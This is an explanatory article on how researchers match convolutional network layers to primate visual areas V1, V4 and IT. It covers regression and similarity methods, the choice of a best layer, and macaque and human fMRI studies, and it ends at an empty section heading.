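# Which layers of convolutional networks match visual areas V1, V4 and IT, and what the match shows

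## The visual areas, the network layers and the two ways of comparing them

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns to recognise objects in photographs. It passes an image through a series of stages, called layers, and the last layer outputs a label such as "teapot". Monkey and human brains also process images in stages. Signals from the eyes reach one area at the back of the cortex, then pass through a chain of further areas that supports object recognition. Since 2013 neuroscientists have compared the layers directly with these brain areas. They show the same pictures to a network and to an animal or a person, record the responses of both, and work out which layer responds most like which area.

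Early network layers usually fit early visual areas best, and deeper layers usually fit higher areas best. This pattern attracted attention because engineers had trained the networks only to label photographs, without fitting their inner layers to brain data. How much researchers can learn from it about the brain or the networks depends heavily on how they make the comparison.

### The ventral stream

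The ventral stream is the chain of visual areas that runs from V1, at the back of the head, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), in the temporal lobe. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, report that each area first responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and that activity specific to the image is present in much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the retina. They take this speed as a sign that the signal flows mostly forward, with little time for loops back to earlier areas. Signals in a standard convolutional network also flow forward, from each layer to the next.

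A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the visual field where a stimulus can change the neuron's firing rate. V1 neurons have small receptive fields and respond best to simple stimuli. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces modern convolutional networks back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's mid-twentieth-century findings in cat V1. The two main types of V1 neuron are simple cells and complex cells. A simple cell responds to a light or dark bar at one place and one angle, and responds less as the bar turns away from that angle. A complex cell also has a preferred angle but responds to the bar at several nearby places. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably combines the output of several simple cells that share a preferred angle but differ slightly in position.

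V2 neurons combine inputs from many V1 neurons, and a good number prefer combinations of edges, such as corners and crosses. V2 neurons also respond more strongly to patches with the statistical structure of natural textures than to matched patches without it, a difference that V1 neurons barely show. V4 is harder to sum up. Tang, Song and colleagues imaged V4 in macaques (*Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, 2020) and found patches less than a millimetre across whose neurons prefer curved contours to straight ones, though neighbouring neurons within a patch differed a good deal in the shapes they preferred. *Mapping curvature domains in human V4 using CBV-sensitive layer-fMRI at 3T* (2025) gives evidence of similar patches in people and lists other properties that drive V4 neurons, including colour, texture, orientation, motion and depth cues from the two eyes.

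IT neurons respond to fairly complex combinations of features, and some respond mainly to faces or to another kind of object. But IT does not have one cell for each object. DiCarlo and colleagues show a typical IT neuron that responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object images, and those images had no obvious feature in common. A downstream neuron could tell which object an image shows from a simple weighted sum over a few hundred IT neurons, even when the object moves, changes size or stands in front of a new background. This sets IT apart from earlier areas, where the same kind of sum does much worse.

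Receptive fields widen from V1 to IT. Researchers measure them in degrees of visual angle, and a little finger held at arm's length covers roughly one degree. Within each area the fields also widen with distance from the centre of gaze, so it is fairer to compare areas by how fast their fields widen. Freeman and Simoncelli, in *Supplementary Information for Metamers of the Ventral Stream* (2011), estimated this rate by pooling twelve sets of recordings, mostly from macaques. The diameter of a field is about 0.21 times its distance from the centre of gaze in V1, 0.46 times in V2 and 0.84 times in V4. Five degrees from the centre, that makes fields about 1, 2.3 and 4.2 degrees wide. In IT the fields are larger and far more variable, and three studies that DiCarlo and colleagues cite found averages of 10, 16.5 and 24.5 degrees. These averages differ partly because laboratories use different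 stimuli and mapping procedures, so the ordering of the areas is much more reliable than any single figure.

The names V1, V4 and IT come from the macaque, and the human counterparts are less certain for areas higher in the visual stream. DiCarlo and colleagues consider the cortex in and around the human lateral occipital complex the likely match for macaque IT.

### What a convolutional layer computes

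A convolutional layer applies three operations to its input, which is the image for the first layer and the previous layer's output for each later layer.

A convolutional layer first filters its input. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3. The computer places it over one patch of the input, multiplies each input value by the weight above it, and adds up the products. It repeats this at every position with the same weights. The resulting sums form a feature map, which shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters and so produces many maps. Each number in a map is the activation of one unit, the network's rough equivalent of a neuron.

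The layer then applies a threshold to each weighted sum. In most networks, negative sums become zero and positive sums stay unchanged, so a unit's activation is max(0, *w·x* + *b*), where *x* is the patch of input, *w* is the filter and *b* is a constant that shifts the threshold. Without a step like this, a single layer of weighted sums could replace the whole stack.

Some layers then apply pooling, which summarises small neighbourhoods of each map, often by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. This shrinks the map, and the result no longer depends on exactly where in the block the pattern was. A filter tuned to an edge at one angle behaves much like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cell, and pooling over nearby positions gives something like their complex cell.

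Stacking these operations makes the units' receptive fields grow. Suppose every filter in a network is 3 by 3 and a 2-by-2 pooling step follows each layer. A unit in the first layer depends on a square of the image 3 pixels wide. A unit in the second layer combines three neighbouring pooled values in each direction, which together cover 8 pixels. The width grows to 18 pixels in the third layer and 38 in the fourth. Without pooling, the widths in the four layers would be only 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels. Pooling also makes the receptive fields of neighbouring units in a deep map centre on places farther apart in the image.

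That arithmetic does not involve learning, so a network with random weights has the same receptive fields as a trained one. Some resemblance between depth in the network and depth in the brain therefore comes from the design, which matters for interpreting layer order. Lindsay argues more generally that engineers deliberately built the spatial maps, stacked stages and growing fields into these networks, so the evidence that they model vision has to come from matches that nobody built in.

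Engineers train the network's filters by showing it labelled photographs and adjusting all its weights a little at a time so that its labels improve. AlexNet, the network that started the current line of work, has eight layers. It won wide attention in 2012 for its performance on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs to be sorted into a thousand categories. AlexNet's last three layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before it and no spatial map remains.

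### Linear predictivity

A layer of AlexNet may have hundreds of thousands of units, while an electrode array in a monkey records from perhaps a hundred sites, each picking up one neuron or a few neighbouring ones. No one knows which unit corresponds to which site, and probably no such pairing exists. Linear predictivity therefore predicts each site's response from a weighted sum of the responses of all the layer's units. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) call this sum a "synthetic neuron" in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*.

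Many later comparisons adopted the procedure that Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) used in *Brain-Score*, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural and behavioural data. The benchmark's first neural data came from two macaques that looked at 2,560 grey-scale images of objects pasted onto natural backgrounds. Each image appeared about 50 times, for 100 milliseconds each time. A recording site's response to an image was its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. Researchers give the network the same images and record the activation of every unit in the layer being tested.

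That leaves one list of responses per site, *y*, with an entry for each image, and a table of activations, *X*, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. The model linking them is

*y* = *Xw* + *e*

where *w* is a list of weights, one per unit, and *e* is whatever the weighted sum fails to capture, including the noise in the recording. The researchers split the images into a training set and a test set. They fit *w* on the training images only. With those weights fixed, they compute predicted responses to the test images and take the Pearson correlation *r* between the predictions and what the site actually did. An *r* of 1 means that predicted and measured responses rise and fall together perfectly, and an *r* of 0 means that the prediction is no help. Each site gets its own *w* and its own *r*. The median over all sites in the area is the layer's score for that split, and the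 average over several random splits is the final score. Schrimpf and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because the values of *r* do not follow a normal distribution across sites.

Studies differ in which score they report. Yamins and colleagues square the correlation to get the share of the variance in a site's responses that the prediction explains, then correct for how much the site's responses vary between showings of the same image. Before any such correction, an *r* of 0.7 is equivalent to 49% of variance explained, so papers can report different scores for the same result. Noise in the recordings also limits how high any score can go. fMRI studies use the same method with voxels in place of sites. A voxel is the smallest volume the scanner measures, and it contains very many neurons.

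Ordinary regression finds the weights that minimize squared error on the training images, which works when images greatly outnumber units. Here the units usually outnumber the images, often by a hundred to one, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, including its noise. For example, if there is one training image, on which two units both have an activation of 1 and the site's response is 2, weights of 1 and 1 reproduce the response, and so do weights of 1,001 and −999. On a second image with activations of 1 and 1.1, the first pair of weights predicts a response of 2.1, while the second predicts about −98.

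Researchers therefore restrict the weights. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus α times the sum of the squared weights, so among solutions that fit about equally well, it selects one with small weights. The value of α has to be chosen from the data. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, for instance, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) try 19 values between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁹ and choose among them by cross-validation. Partial least squares regression instead finds a small number of combinations of units that vary together with the neural responses, and regresses on those combinations alone. Schrimpf and colleagues use 25 combinations, after reducing each layer to 1,000 dimensions. They compute that reduction from separate ImageNet photographs, so it doesn't depend on which images are in the test set.

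Newer recordings often use many images shown once for fitting and a few shown repeatedly for testing. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* (2026) uses one such data set, with recordings from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques. The animals saw more than 20,000 natural images once each and another 100 images, used only for testing, 30 times each. Responses to single showings are noisy, but thousands of them are enough to estimate the weights well, and the repeats make the test responses less noisy.

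### Representational similarity analysis

The other common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), fits no weights. It compares two systems by whether the same pairs of images produce similar responses in both. For every pair of images, the researcher computes how different the two response patterns are across all the recorded sites. This distance is usually one minus the correlation between the patterns, so it is 0 for identical patterns and about 1 for unrelated ones. The same calculation on the units of a network layer gives a second list of distances for the same pairs, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two lists.

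An example with four images, two faces and two cars, shows the whole procedure. Four images make six pairs. The distances below are invented.

| Pair | IT | Late layer | Early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 and face 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Car 1 and car 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Face 1 and car 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Face 1 and car 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Face 2 and car 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Face 2 and car 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

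In IT the two faces produce similar patterns, as do the two cars, and each face is far from each car. The late layer has the same arrangement with small deviations, and its column correlates with the IT column at about 0.96. In the early layer the closest pair is face 2 and car 1. That could easily happen if both objects were on the left of the picture against a dark background, because early layers respond to local edges and contrast. The two faces, perhaps photographed from different sides, are furthest apart. The early layer's column correlates with the IT column at about −0.55. On this evidence the late layer matches IT better, and the calculation doesn't require matching individual units to neurons.

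Real studies use many more images. A set of *n* images makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 2,560 images of Brain-Score would give over three million. These pairs are not independent evidence, since each image appears in 2,559 of them.

*How can a neural network be like the brain?*, a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, explains the difference between regression and RSA using tables. The table of activations and the table of neural responses have the same rows, one per image, but different numbers of columns. Regression learns a mapping from one set of columns to the other. RSA converts each table into a square one with a row and a column for each image. The two square tables are the same size, so they can be correlated directly.

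Regression and RSA can score the same layer differently. Suppose that only 50 of a layer's 1,000 units carry anything that resembles IT. Regression can put nearly all the weight on those 50 and produce a high score. RSA counts every unit without reweighting, so the other 950 will dominate the result. Lindsay sees regression's selective weighting as a possible advantage because it brings out the features that matter for the fit, but also sees an advantage in RSA, which compares a whole population at once, while regression handles one neuron or voxel at a time. The selective weighting can also be seen as a weakness. A layer that contains a great deal besides what IT contains can still predict IT well, so a high score does not by itself mean that the layer as a whole resembles IT. Researchers choose between the methods as much from habit as from principle; according to the xcorr post, human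 neuroscience settled on RSA and single-neuron work on regression. The two methods need not rank the same networks in the same order, and researchers have since proposed stricter mappings than either.

### Best-layer assignment

Each method scores one layer against one area. To choose which layer stands for an area, researchers usually score all the candidate layers and keep the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-layer assignment. Schrimpf and colleagues tested every candidate layer of each network on both V4 and IT and reported the best one for each area. For VGG-19, the best layer for V4 was the pooling stage at the end of the third of its five convolutional blocks. Layer order is the pattern in which the best-scoring layer gets deeper from V1 to IT.

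The rule can choose only from a list of candidate layers that people have drawn up. Schrimpf and colleagues picked their candidates by hand, at several depths in each network, and followed the network's natural divisions. In a ResNet, whose layers come in blocks, they used the output of each block but not the activations inside it. That is sensible, but another laboratory could choose different candidates and get a different best layer. People still choose the layers on the current platform. BERG, a tool that simulates neural responses with the models on Brain-Score, relies on whoever submitted a model to have named the layer that best predicts each area. Höfling and colleagues use a more mechanical rule, taking up to 15 equally spaced blocks per network, which excludes two thirds of the blocks in a 45-block network.

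Another weakness is that neighbouring layers often score almost the same. Each layer computes its output from the one before, and each block in a ResNet adds its result to the signal that came in, so neighbouring layers hold much the same information. If a weighted sum of one layer's units predicts neural responses well, a similar sum will nearly always exist in the next layer. Even whole networks differ little: the 25 in Schrimpf and colleagues' main table, some of them very different in design, score between 0.542 and 0.606 on IT. The gap between adjacent layers of one network will usually be smaller still, and a different sample of neurons or images could change which layer scores higher. "Layer 7 is V4" is therefore usually a much stronger claim than the data support, and "V4 fits best somewhere in the middle" is more accurate. A plot of the scores for all the layers is more informative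 than the name of the best one, because it shows whether the scores peak at all.

Reporting only the best layer's score also tends to overstate how well a network matches the brain. Suppose that 15 layers all have a true score of 0.55, and that chance shifts each measured score by about 0.01 either way. The highest measured score will then be about 0.567 on average. With five layers it would be about 0.562, so a network with more candidate layers gets a slightly larger boost. In practice the bias is smaller, because the layers of one network are tested on the same images and sites, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Holding out test images does not remove the bias if the same images are used to choose the layer, because it only guards against overfitting the weights. Schrimpf and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they reported. Höfling and colleagues avoid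 the problem by choosing the layer on the training data, averaged over all their human subjects, and scoring only that layer on the test data.

Some researchers combine layers instead of picking the single best one. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (Storrs and colleagues, 2021) uses RSA to compare human IT with a weighted combination of a network's layers, and checks the weights by cross-validation. A combination usually fits better than any one layer, but it doesn't show where in the network an area belongs. CORnet-S instead has four stages, each assigned to a visual area in advance, and Brain-Score tests the network on that assignment.

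## Macaque V4 and IT: the 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues

In the early 2010s neuroscientists could predict the responses of V1 neurons to new images fairly well, but they had no model that did the same for V4 or IT. Much of the work on V4 tried to describe what its neurons prefer, such as curved contours, in the hope of using those descriptions to model IT. Yamins and colleagues started instead from object recognition, which IT supports. They looked for networks that recognise objects well and then checked whether their layers resembled IT and V4.

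### The images and the recordings

The test images had to be hard, because older vision models can recognise objects that always appear in the same pose. The team placed three-dimensional computer models of 64 objects, eight in each of eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables), on cluttered natural scenes. The scenes were chosen at random, so the background gave no clue to the object. The 5,760 images came in three levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, the objects had a fixed size, position and angle. At the highest, they could turn through 180 degrees on any axis, vary in size by a factor of 2.5 and appear anywhere in the frame.

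Two macaques saw each image for 100 milliseconds at a time while electrode arrays recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The researchers trained linear classifiers to identify an image's category from the firing rates, and gave people the same task online. Classifiers using the IT sites were about as accurate as people at every level of difficulty. Those using the V4 sites were about as accurate on easy images but much less accurate on hard ones. The gap between IT and V4 was nearly as large when the objects did not change position, so IT's larger receptive fields cannot fully explain it.

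### Thousands of candidate networks

The team next ran several thousand small convolutional networks on the same images. Each had one to three layers, and 57 settings fixed its design, including filter size, thresholds and the kind of pooling. The filter weights were random, drawn from a range that the settings also controlled. The team measured each network's recognition accuracy, using a linear classifier to read the category from the output layer, and its linear predictivity for IT, which is the share of explainable variance it predicted at the median site.

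Yamins and colleagues tested three batches of networks. In the first, 2,016 networks had settings chosen at random, and recognition accuracy correlated with IT predictivity at *r* = 0.55. In the second, a search algorithm adjusted the settings of 2,043 networks to improve recognition, and the correlation was 0.78. In the third, the algorithm adjusted the settings of 1,876 networks to predict the IT sites directly, and the correlation was 0.80. Recognition accuracy therefore accounts for about 30% of the variance in IT predictivity among the random networks and about 61% among those optimised for recognition (the squares of the correlations).

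The rise in correlation from 0.55 to 0.78 may partly reflect a wider range of accuracy among the networks. Optimisation tends to widen that range, which tends to raise a correlation even if the underlying relation stays the same. The same experiment gave stronger evidence that recognition and IT fit are linked. The best networks from the search for recognition predicted IT as well as the best networks from the search for IT fit, although the search for recognition used no neural data. Selecting networks for IT fit, however, did not produce the best recognisers. No single setting correlated with IT predictivity nearly as strongly as recognition did. If the networks had resembled IT merely because their top layers had large receptive fields, for example, receptive field size should have correlated strongly with IT predictivity.

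### A four-layer network found without neural data

Small networks with random filters do badly on the hardest images, so the team needed a stronger network to see whether the trend continued. They built one using hierarchical modular optimisation (HMO), which combines small networks that make different mistakes into a large one. Yamins, Hong and colleagues had described the method in 2013 in *Hierarchical Modular Optimization of Convolutional Networks Achieves Representations Similar to Macaque IT*.

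A search algorithm tries many small networks on a recognition task and records which images each one gets wrong. Boosting, a standard statistical method, then picks ten networks whose errors complement one another, and the procedure joins their outputs side by side. The search then repeats, scoring new networks only on the images that the combined network got wrong, so they specialise in what the earlier ones could not do. After three such rounds, the combined output can feed a further stage built in the same way. The resulting network, also called HMO, has four layers and 1,250 outputs.

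Engineers trained AlexNet by adjusting every filter weight. The HMO search instead chose the network's design and the mean and spread of its filter weights, but left the individual weights random. The team explained this to its reviewers in an exchange published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the 2013 paper.

The recognition task for the search used 4,500 images of 36 objects. None of the objects, categories or backgrounds appeared in the test images shown to the monkeys, which the team made with different lighting and rendering software. The team therefore designed HMO without using the neural recordings or the test images. On the test images, a linear classifier using HMO's top layer was about as accurate as one using the IT sites, even at the highest level of difficulty, where every older model in the comparison failed.

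### The fit to IT and V4, layer by layer

The researchers used neural data only in the last step, when they fitted a weighted sum of each layer's units to the responses at each recording site. The table gives the median share of explainable variance that Yamins and colleagues report for each layer and for some of their control models.

| Predictor | IT (168 sites) | V4 (128 sites) |
|---|---|---|
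| HMO layer 1 | 4% | 8% |
| HMO layer 2 | 21% | 48% |
| HMO layer 3 | 36% | 52% |
| HMO layer 4 (top) | 48% | 33% |
| V1-like model | 16% | 11% |
| V2-like model | 26% | 34% |
| HMAX | 25% | 24% |
| Category labels alone | 15% | 8% |

Each successive layer predicted IT better, and the top layer reached 48.5% (plus or minus 1.3). For V4, the scores rose to 51.7% (plus or minus 2.3) at the third layer and then fell by almost 19 points, leaving the top layer no better than a hand-built model of V2. The third layer therefore predicted V4 better than IT, while the top layer did the reverse. A general difference in quality between the layers could not produce this reversal, because a layer with more useful features of every kind would have predicted both areas better.

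The exact positions are less certain. Layers 2 and 3 differ by about four points on V4, which is not much more than the margin of error, so the data place V4 in the middle of the network but do not show which of the two layers matches it better. The last layer predicted IT best, so the study cannot show whether a fifth layer would have done better still. The first layer could not be matched to an area because the team did not record from V1 or V2, and it predicted both V4 and IT less well than the V1-like model did. Later work with V1 recordings and human fMRI filled in the rest of the order.

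The margins of error come from repeating the analysis with different splits of the images, so they don't show how much the scores would change with other sites or other animals. One of the two macaques supplied 110 of the 168 IT sites, so the median depends mostly on that animal. In the reply to reviewers that NeurIPS published, the team reported that HMO predicted one monkey's neurons better and AlexNet the other's, and that one monkey's neurons predicted the other's no better than either network did. The arrays were in slightly different parts of IT in the two animals, and the researchers wondered whether IT should count as a single area.

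### What the controls rule out

A score of 48% is hard to interpret without scores from simpler models for comparison. The simplest control used the raw pixels of the image. Another used SIFT, a set of hand-designed features from computer vision. The V1-like model consisted of Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles and are the textbook description of simple cells, and the V2-like model used combinations of these filters. HMAX is an older hierarchical model of the ventral stream whose top units have receptive fields about as large as those in IT. The team trained HMAX on the test images themselves, which gave it an advantage.

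HMO's top layer predicted IT much better than any of these models, explaining nearly twice as much variance as HMAX or the V2-like model. HMAX predicted IT better than SIFT or the V1-like model did, but was not significantly different from the V2-like model. HMAX is the most useful comparison because, like HMO, it has a stack of filtering and pooling stages and large receptive fields at the top. Those two properties can account for perhaps half of HMO's fit to IT, and the rest must come from how the search set up the stages.

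The test images fall into eight categories, and IT neurons respond differently to different categories, so any system that sorts the images correctly might predict IT responses, however it works internally. To test this, the team used what they call an ideal observer, a hypothetical model that receives the correct category label of every image and no other information.

A regression given only category labels can at best predict each site's average response to each category, so it makes the same prediction for every car, whatever the size or angle. This explained 15% of the variance in IT, against HMO's 48.5%. IT sites carry category information, but most of what HMO predicts about them is variation within categories, which depends on which car is shown and how it appears in the image. A second ideal observer, which received all the variables, also fell significantly short of HMO.

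The category observer explained only 8% of the variance in V4, which the paper describes as "effectively" none. A middle layer of HMO, which had not been trained for any particular task, explained half. V4 is therefore a stronger test of the approach than IT, because the search selected HMO only for how well it named objects, and V4 responses hardly depend on what the object is.

Yamins and colleagues conclude that recognition performance and a hierarchical design together produce a resemblance to IT, and that neither is sufficient alone. The ideal observer supports the claim that performance is not sufficient. The thousands of small networks support the claim that hierarchical design is not sufficient, since they all belonged to the same hierarchical family and many of them predicted IT poorly. The controls cannot show that a hierarchy of convolutional layers is necessary. The category observer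 works from eight possible labels and HMO's top layer from 1,250 numbers per image, so quite different systems that also carry rich information about pose and shape might resemble IT too.

### AlexNet, and V4 as a predictor of IT

AlexNet and a similar eight-layer network that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus described in 2013 both outperformed HMO at recognition. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, compared all three networks with the same laboratory's V4 and IT recordings. They used 1,960 images from seven categories, and the monkeys had seen each image 47 times.

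The main comparison measured how well a classifier could decode an object's category from a set of responses. Unlike a network's activations, the recordings are noisy and cover only a tiny sample of IT. To make the comparison fair, the researchers took 80 units at random from a late layer of each network (the top layer of HMO, the second-to-last layer of the other two), added noise like that in the recordings, and compared them with 80 IT sites. The Zeiler and Fergus network matched IT. AlexNet and HMO performed worse than IT but better than V4, and the older models performed near chance. The ranking was the same for samples of 10 to 160 sites.

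This result concerns the information that a simple classifier can extract, and it does not show that the whole network is equal to the whole visual system. People who saw the images for 100 milliseconds were right 85% of the time on average, against 77% for the networks. Cadieu and colleagues think the true gap was probably larger, because the networks' classifiers had trained on most of the images with the correct labels and the people had not.

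In the same paper, AlexNet and the Zeiler and Fergus network predicted the IT sites better than HMO did. The order was reversed in the earlier reply to reviewers, which used a different selection of images, so small differences between networks deserve little weight. The V4 sites also predicted the IT sites about as well as the networks did, using the same kind of regression. This complicates the 2014 result, because V4 is a different area and supports much poorer recognition on these images. Predicting IT this well is therefore not enough to make something a model of IT.

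V4 and the networks seem to predict different parts of the IT response. Across IT sites, the scores from V4 and from the Zeiler and Fergus network correlated at 0.48, whereas those from AlexNet and the Zeiler and Fergus network correlated at 0.96. Cadieu and colleagues suggest that V4 recordings may share with IT some internal dynamics unrelated to the image's content, which a network given only the image could not predict. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

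For a similarity analysis, Yamins and colleagues in 2014 used HMO to predict the responses of every IT site, then computed the distances between objects from those predictions. These distances agreed with those from the recorded responses almost as well as two halves of the recorded IT sites agreed with each other, even for categories that were not used to fit the regression. Cadieu and colleagues repeated the analysis with and without the regression step. AlexNet and the Zeiler and Fergus network came within the noise limit when the step was included. Without it, both networks and HMO differed from IT by more than noise could explain, and HMO was no closer to IT than the V4 sites were. Much of the near-perfect population-level match therefore depended on reweighting the units to fit IT.

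Even the best of the three networks left more than 40% of the explainable IT variance unexplained. Timing may account for some of this gap. The study averaged each response from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, which mixes the first wave of activity with later activity. Kar (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, reports that the top layers of convolutional networks predicted about 50% of the variance at the start of the IT response but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds. By then signals have had time to loop back through the cortex, and a purely feedforward network has no equivalent of this feedback.

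### The same order in VGG16

The layer order for V4 and IT also holds in a deeper network, and researchers now use it as a tool. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, Bonnen, Eldridge and Davachi (2023) used the network VGG16 as a model of the ventral stream to study perirhinal cortex, a region just beyond the stream that may or may not take part in perception. VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three fully connected layers, and had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They fitted its layers to V4 and IT recordings that James DiCarlo's laboratory published in 2015.

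The V4 fits peaked at pool3, the pooling stage at the end of the third block, with a noise-corrected *r* of 0.95. The IT fits peaked at conv5_1, the first layer of the fifth block, at 0.88. Layers in the first half of the network predicted V4 better than those in the second half (*p* = 0.015), while layers in the second half predicted IT better (*p* = 0.002). Brain-Score's analysis of the closely related VGG-19 had also put V4 at the end of the third block, but the two results are not fully independent because both use recordings from DiCarlo's laboratory.

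Unlike HMO, VGG16 has layers after the one that best fits IT, and the IT scores do not rise further in those layers. But the peak is shallow. Bonnen and colleagues later used fc6 as their model of IT because it fitted the recordings about as well as conv5_1 and had fewer dimensions. The correlations of 0.95 and 0.88 also look much higher than the 2014 scores, even after squaring, which gives about 90% and 77% of the variance. The studies differ in network, images and noise correction, so the gap does not measure progress. The difference between the V4 and IT scores also means little, because the standard deviations are large (0.30 for V4 and 0.16 for IT).

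Bonnen and colleagues used fc6 as a model of IT to reanalyze an experiment in which monkeys had sorted pictures that blended cats and dogs in varying proportions. Monkeys without perirhinal cortex had done as well as intact ones, which had seemed to show that the region plays no part in perception. A linear classifier on fc6 reproduced the average choices of both groups almost exactly. This suggests that the ventral stream was enough for the task, so the lesions could not have revealed a perceptual role for perirhinal cortex even if it has one. The network did less well on individual pictures, where its choices differed from a monkey's more than the monkeys' choices differed from one another.

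## Human fMRI: the gradient from V1 to lateral occipital cortex

The macaque recordings covered V4 and IT but not V1 or V2, so only two areas could be matched to network layers. Functional MRI can cover the areas from V1 to lateral occipital cortex (LO) in one person, recording from thousands of voxels at once. It measures blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after neurons in a patch of cortex become more active. LO, the highest area in the main study, is part of the lateral occipital complex, the likely human counterpart of macaque IT.

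### Assigning each voxel to a layer

Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used existing fMRI data from a man who viewed greyscale photographs. He saw 1,750 photographs twice each, for fitting, and another 120 thirteen times each, for testing. The data covered 25,915 voxels in occipital cortex, each about 2 by 2 by 2.5 millimetres. The network, CNN-S, has the same arrangement of eight layers as AlexNet and was trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

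The researchers fitted eight ridge regressions to every voxel, one for each layer. They split the 1,750 training images into five parts, held out each part in turn, fitted the weights on the other four, and measured the error on the held-out part. Each voxel was assigned the layer with the lowest error. They then dropped the voxels that no layer predicted better than chance, refitted the rest on all the training images, and measured *r* on the 120 test images. Because they didn't use the test images to choose the layer, the scores avoid the upward bias that comes from choosing and scoring a layer on the same images.

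Only 13% of the voxels survived. The share was 30% in V1, V2, V4 and LO, and 8% elsewhere. The researchers later added a second man from the same data set, whose recordings were harder to predict, and 16% of his voxels in the four areas survived. The table gives the median *r* on the test images and the mean layer number for the surviving voxels.

| Area | Median *r*, first man | Median *r*, second man | Mean layer, first man | Mean layer, second man |
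|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| V2 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| V4 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| LO | 0.30 | 0.29 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

The claim of a gradient comes from the last two columns. In both men the mean layer rises at every step from V1 to LO. Güçlü and van Gerven also compared the spread of layer numbers between each pair of areas, and every pair differed significantly except V4 and LO in the second man (*p* = 0.12). On a map of the cortex, the assigned layers get deeper from the back of the head toward the front, and most voxels assigned to the fully connected layers lie in front of LO.

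The median *r* also falls along the stream, from 0.51 in V1 to 0.30 in LO. Without any correction for noise, the network explains about 26% of the variance in a typical V1 voxel and about 9% in a typical LO voxel. Accuracy was higher in voxels with a cleaner signal and for layers with higher average activity, and the researchers think these two factors explain part of the fall. The fall therefore does not show that the network is a worse model of LO than of V1.

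The paper's title refers to a gradient in complexity, which the researchers inferred from the network's features. They reconstructed the image pattern that drives each of the network's 1,888 convolutional feature maps, and a volunteer sorted the patterns into nine classes, from blobs and edges up to whole objects. The volunteer put 99% of the first layer's patterns in the simple classes and 55% of the fifth layer's in the most complex ones. The researchers then assigned each group of voxels the complexity, receptive field size and tolerance to small shifts of its layer, but did not measure these properties in the voxels. The data show directly that voxels further along the stream fit deeper layers, and it is a reasonable inference that these voxels respond to more complex features.

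The paper's second argument, that information flows mainly between neighbouring visual areas, is weaker. Güçlü and van Gerven based it on their finding that voxel groups assigned to neighbouring layers had more closely related responses than groups assigned to distant layers, after controlling for the other groups. But they calculated this from predicted responses, and predictions from neighbouring layers should resemble each other anyway.

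The control models provide better evidence for the gradient. A model built from hand-designed edge filters predicted all four areas, even V1, less accurately than the network did. Nine other networks trained on ImageNet predicted voxel responses about as well and showed the same gradient. Nine copies of CNN-S with random weights predicted every area less accurately and showed no gradient.

### How much voxels within one area differ

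The voxels within each area vary widely around its mean layer. The standard error of the means is at most 0.1, but it measures only how precisely each mean is known. In an area with 400 surviving voxels, a standard error of 0.1 implies that single voxels typically fall two layers from the mean.

The spread is easier to see in another analysis, in which the researchers replaced the eight layers with the nine classes of feature and tested which class best predicted each voxel. Contrast or edge features were the best predictors for about 66% of V1 voxels, and object parts or whole objects were the best for 66% of LO voxels. The middle areas were more mixed, with contours and textures best for 32% of V2 voxels and shapes and textures best for 27% of V4 voxels. Some voxels in early areas matched deep layers best, and some in later areas matched shallow ones.

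Part of this variety may be real, since neurophysiologists have found neurons with simple preferences in higher areas of the monkey brain and neurons with complex preferences in lower ones. Part of it is probably error, because neighbouring layers hold similar information and 1,750 images are few for choosing between them voxel by voxel. Such random errors would push every area's average towards the middle of the network, so they would flatten a gradient and would be unlikely to create one. The averages are therefore much more trustworthy than the layer assigned to any single voxel, but they are still uncertain by about a layer. V4's average layer is 3.0 in one man and 3.9 in the other, a larger difference than that between V1 and V2 in either man.

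The researchers also used the model to identify which photograph the first man was looking at. They predicted the voxel responses to 1,870 candidate photographs and picked the one whose prediction came closest to the recorded responses. They picked the right photograph 95% of the time using voxels from V1 and V2, and 38% of the time using voxels from V4 and LO. The wrong choices made with V4 and LO voxels were usually similar in meaning to the right photograph but laid out differently, as one would expect if these higher areas keep less information about an image's exact layout.

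### Similarity analysis in human and macaque IT

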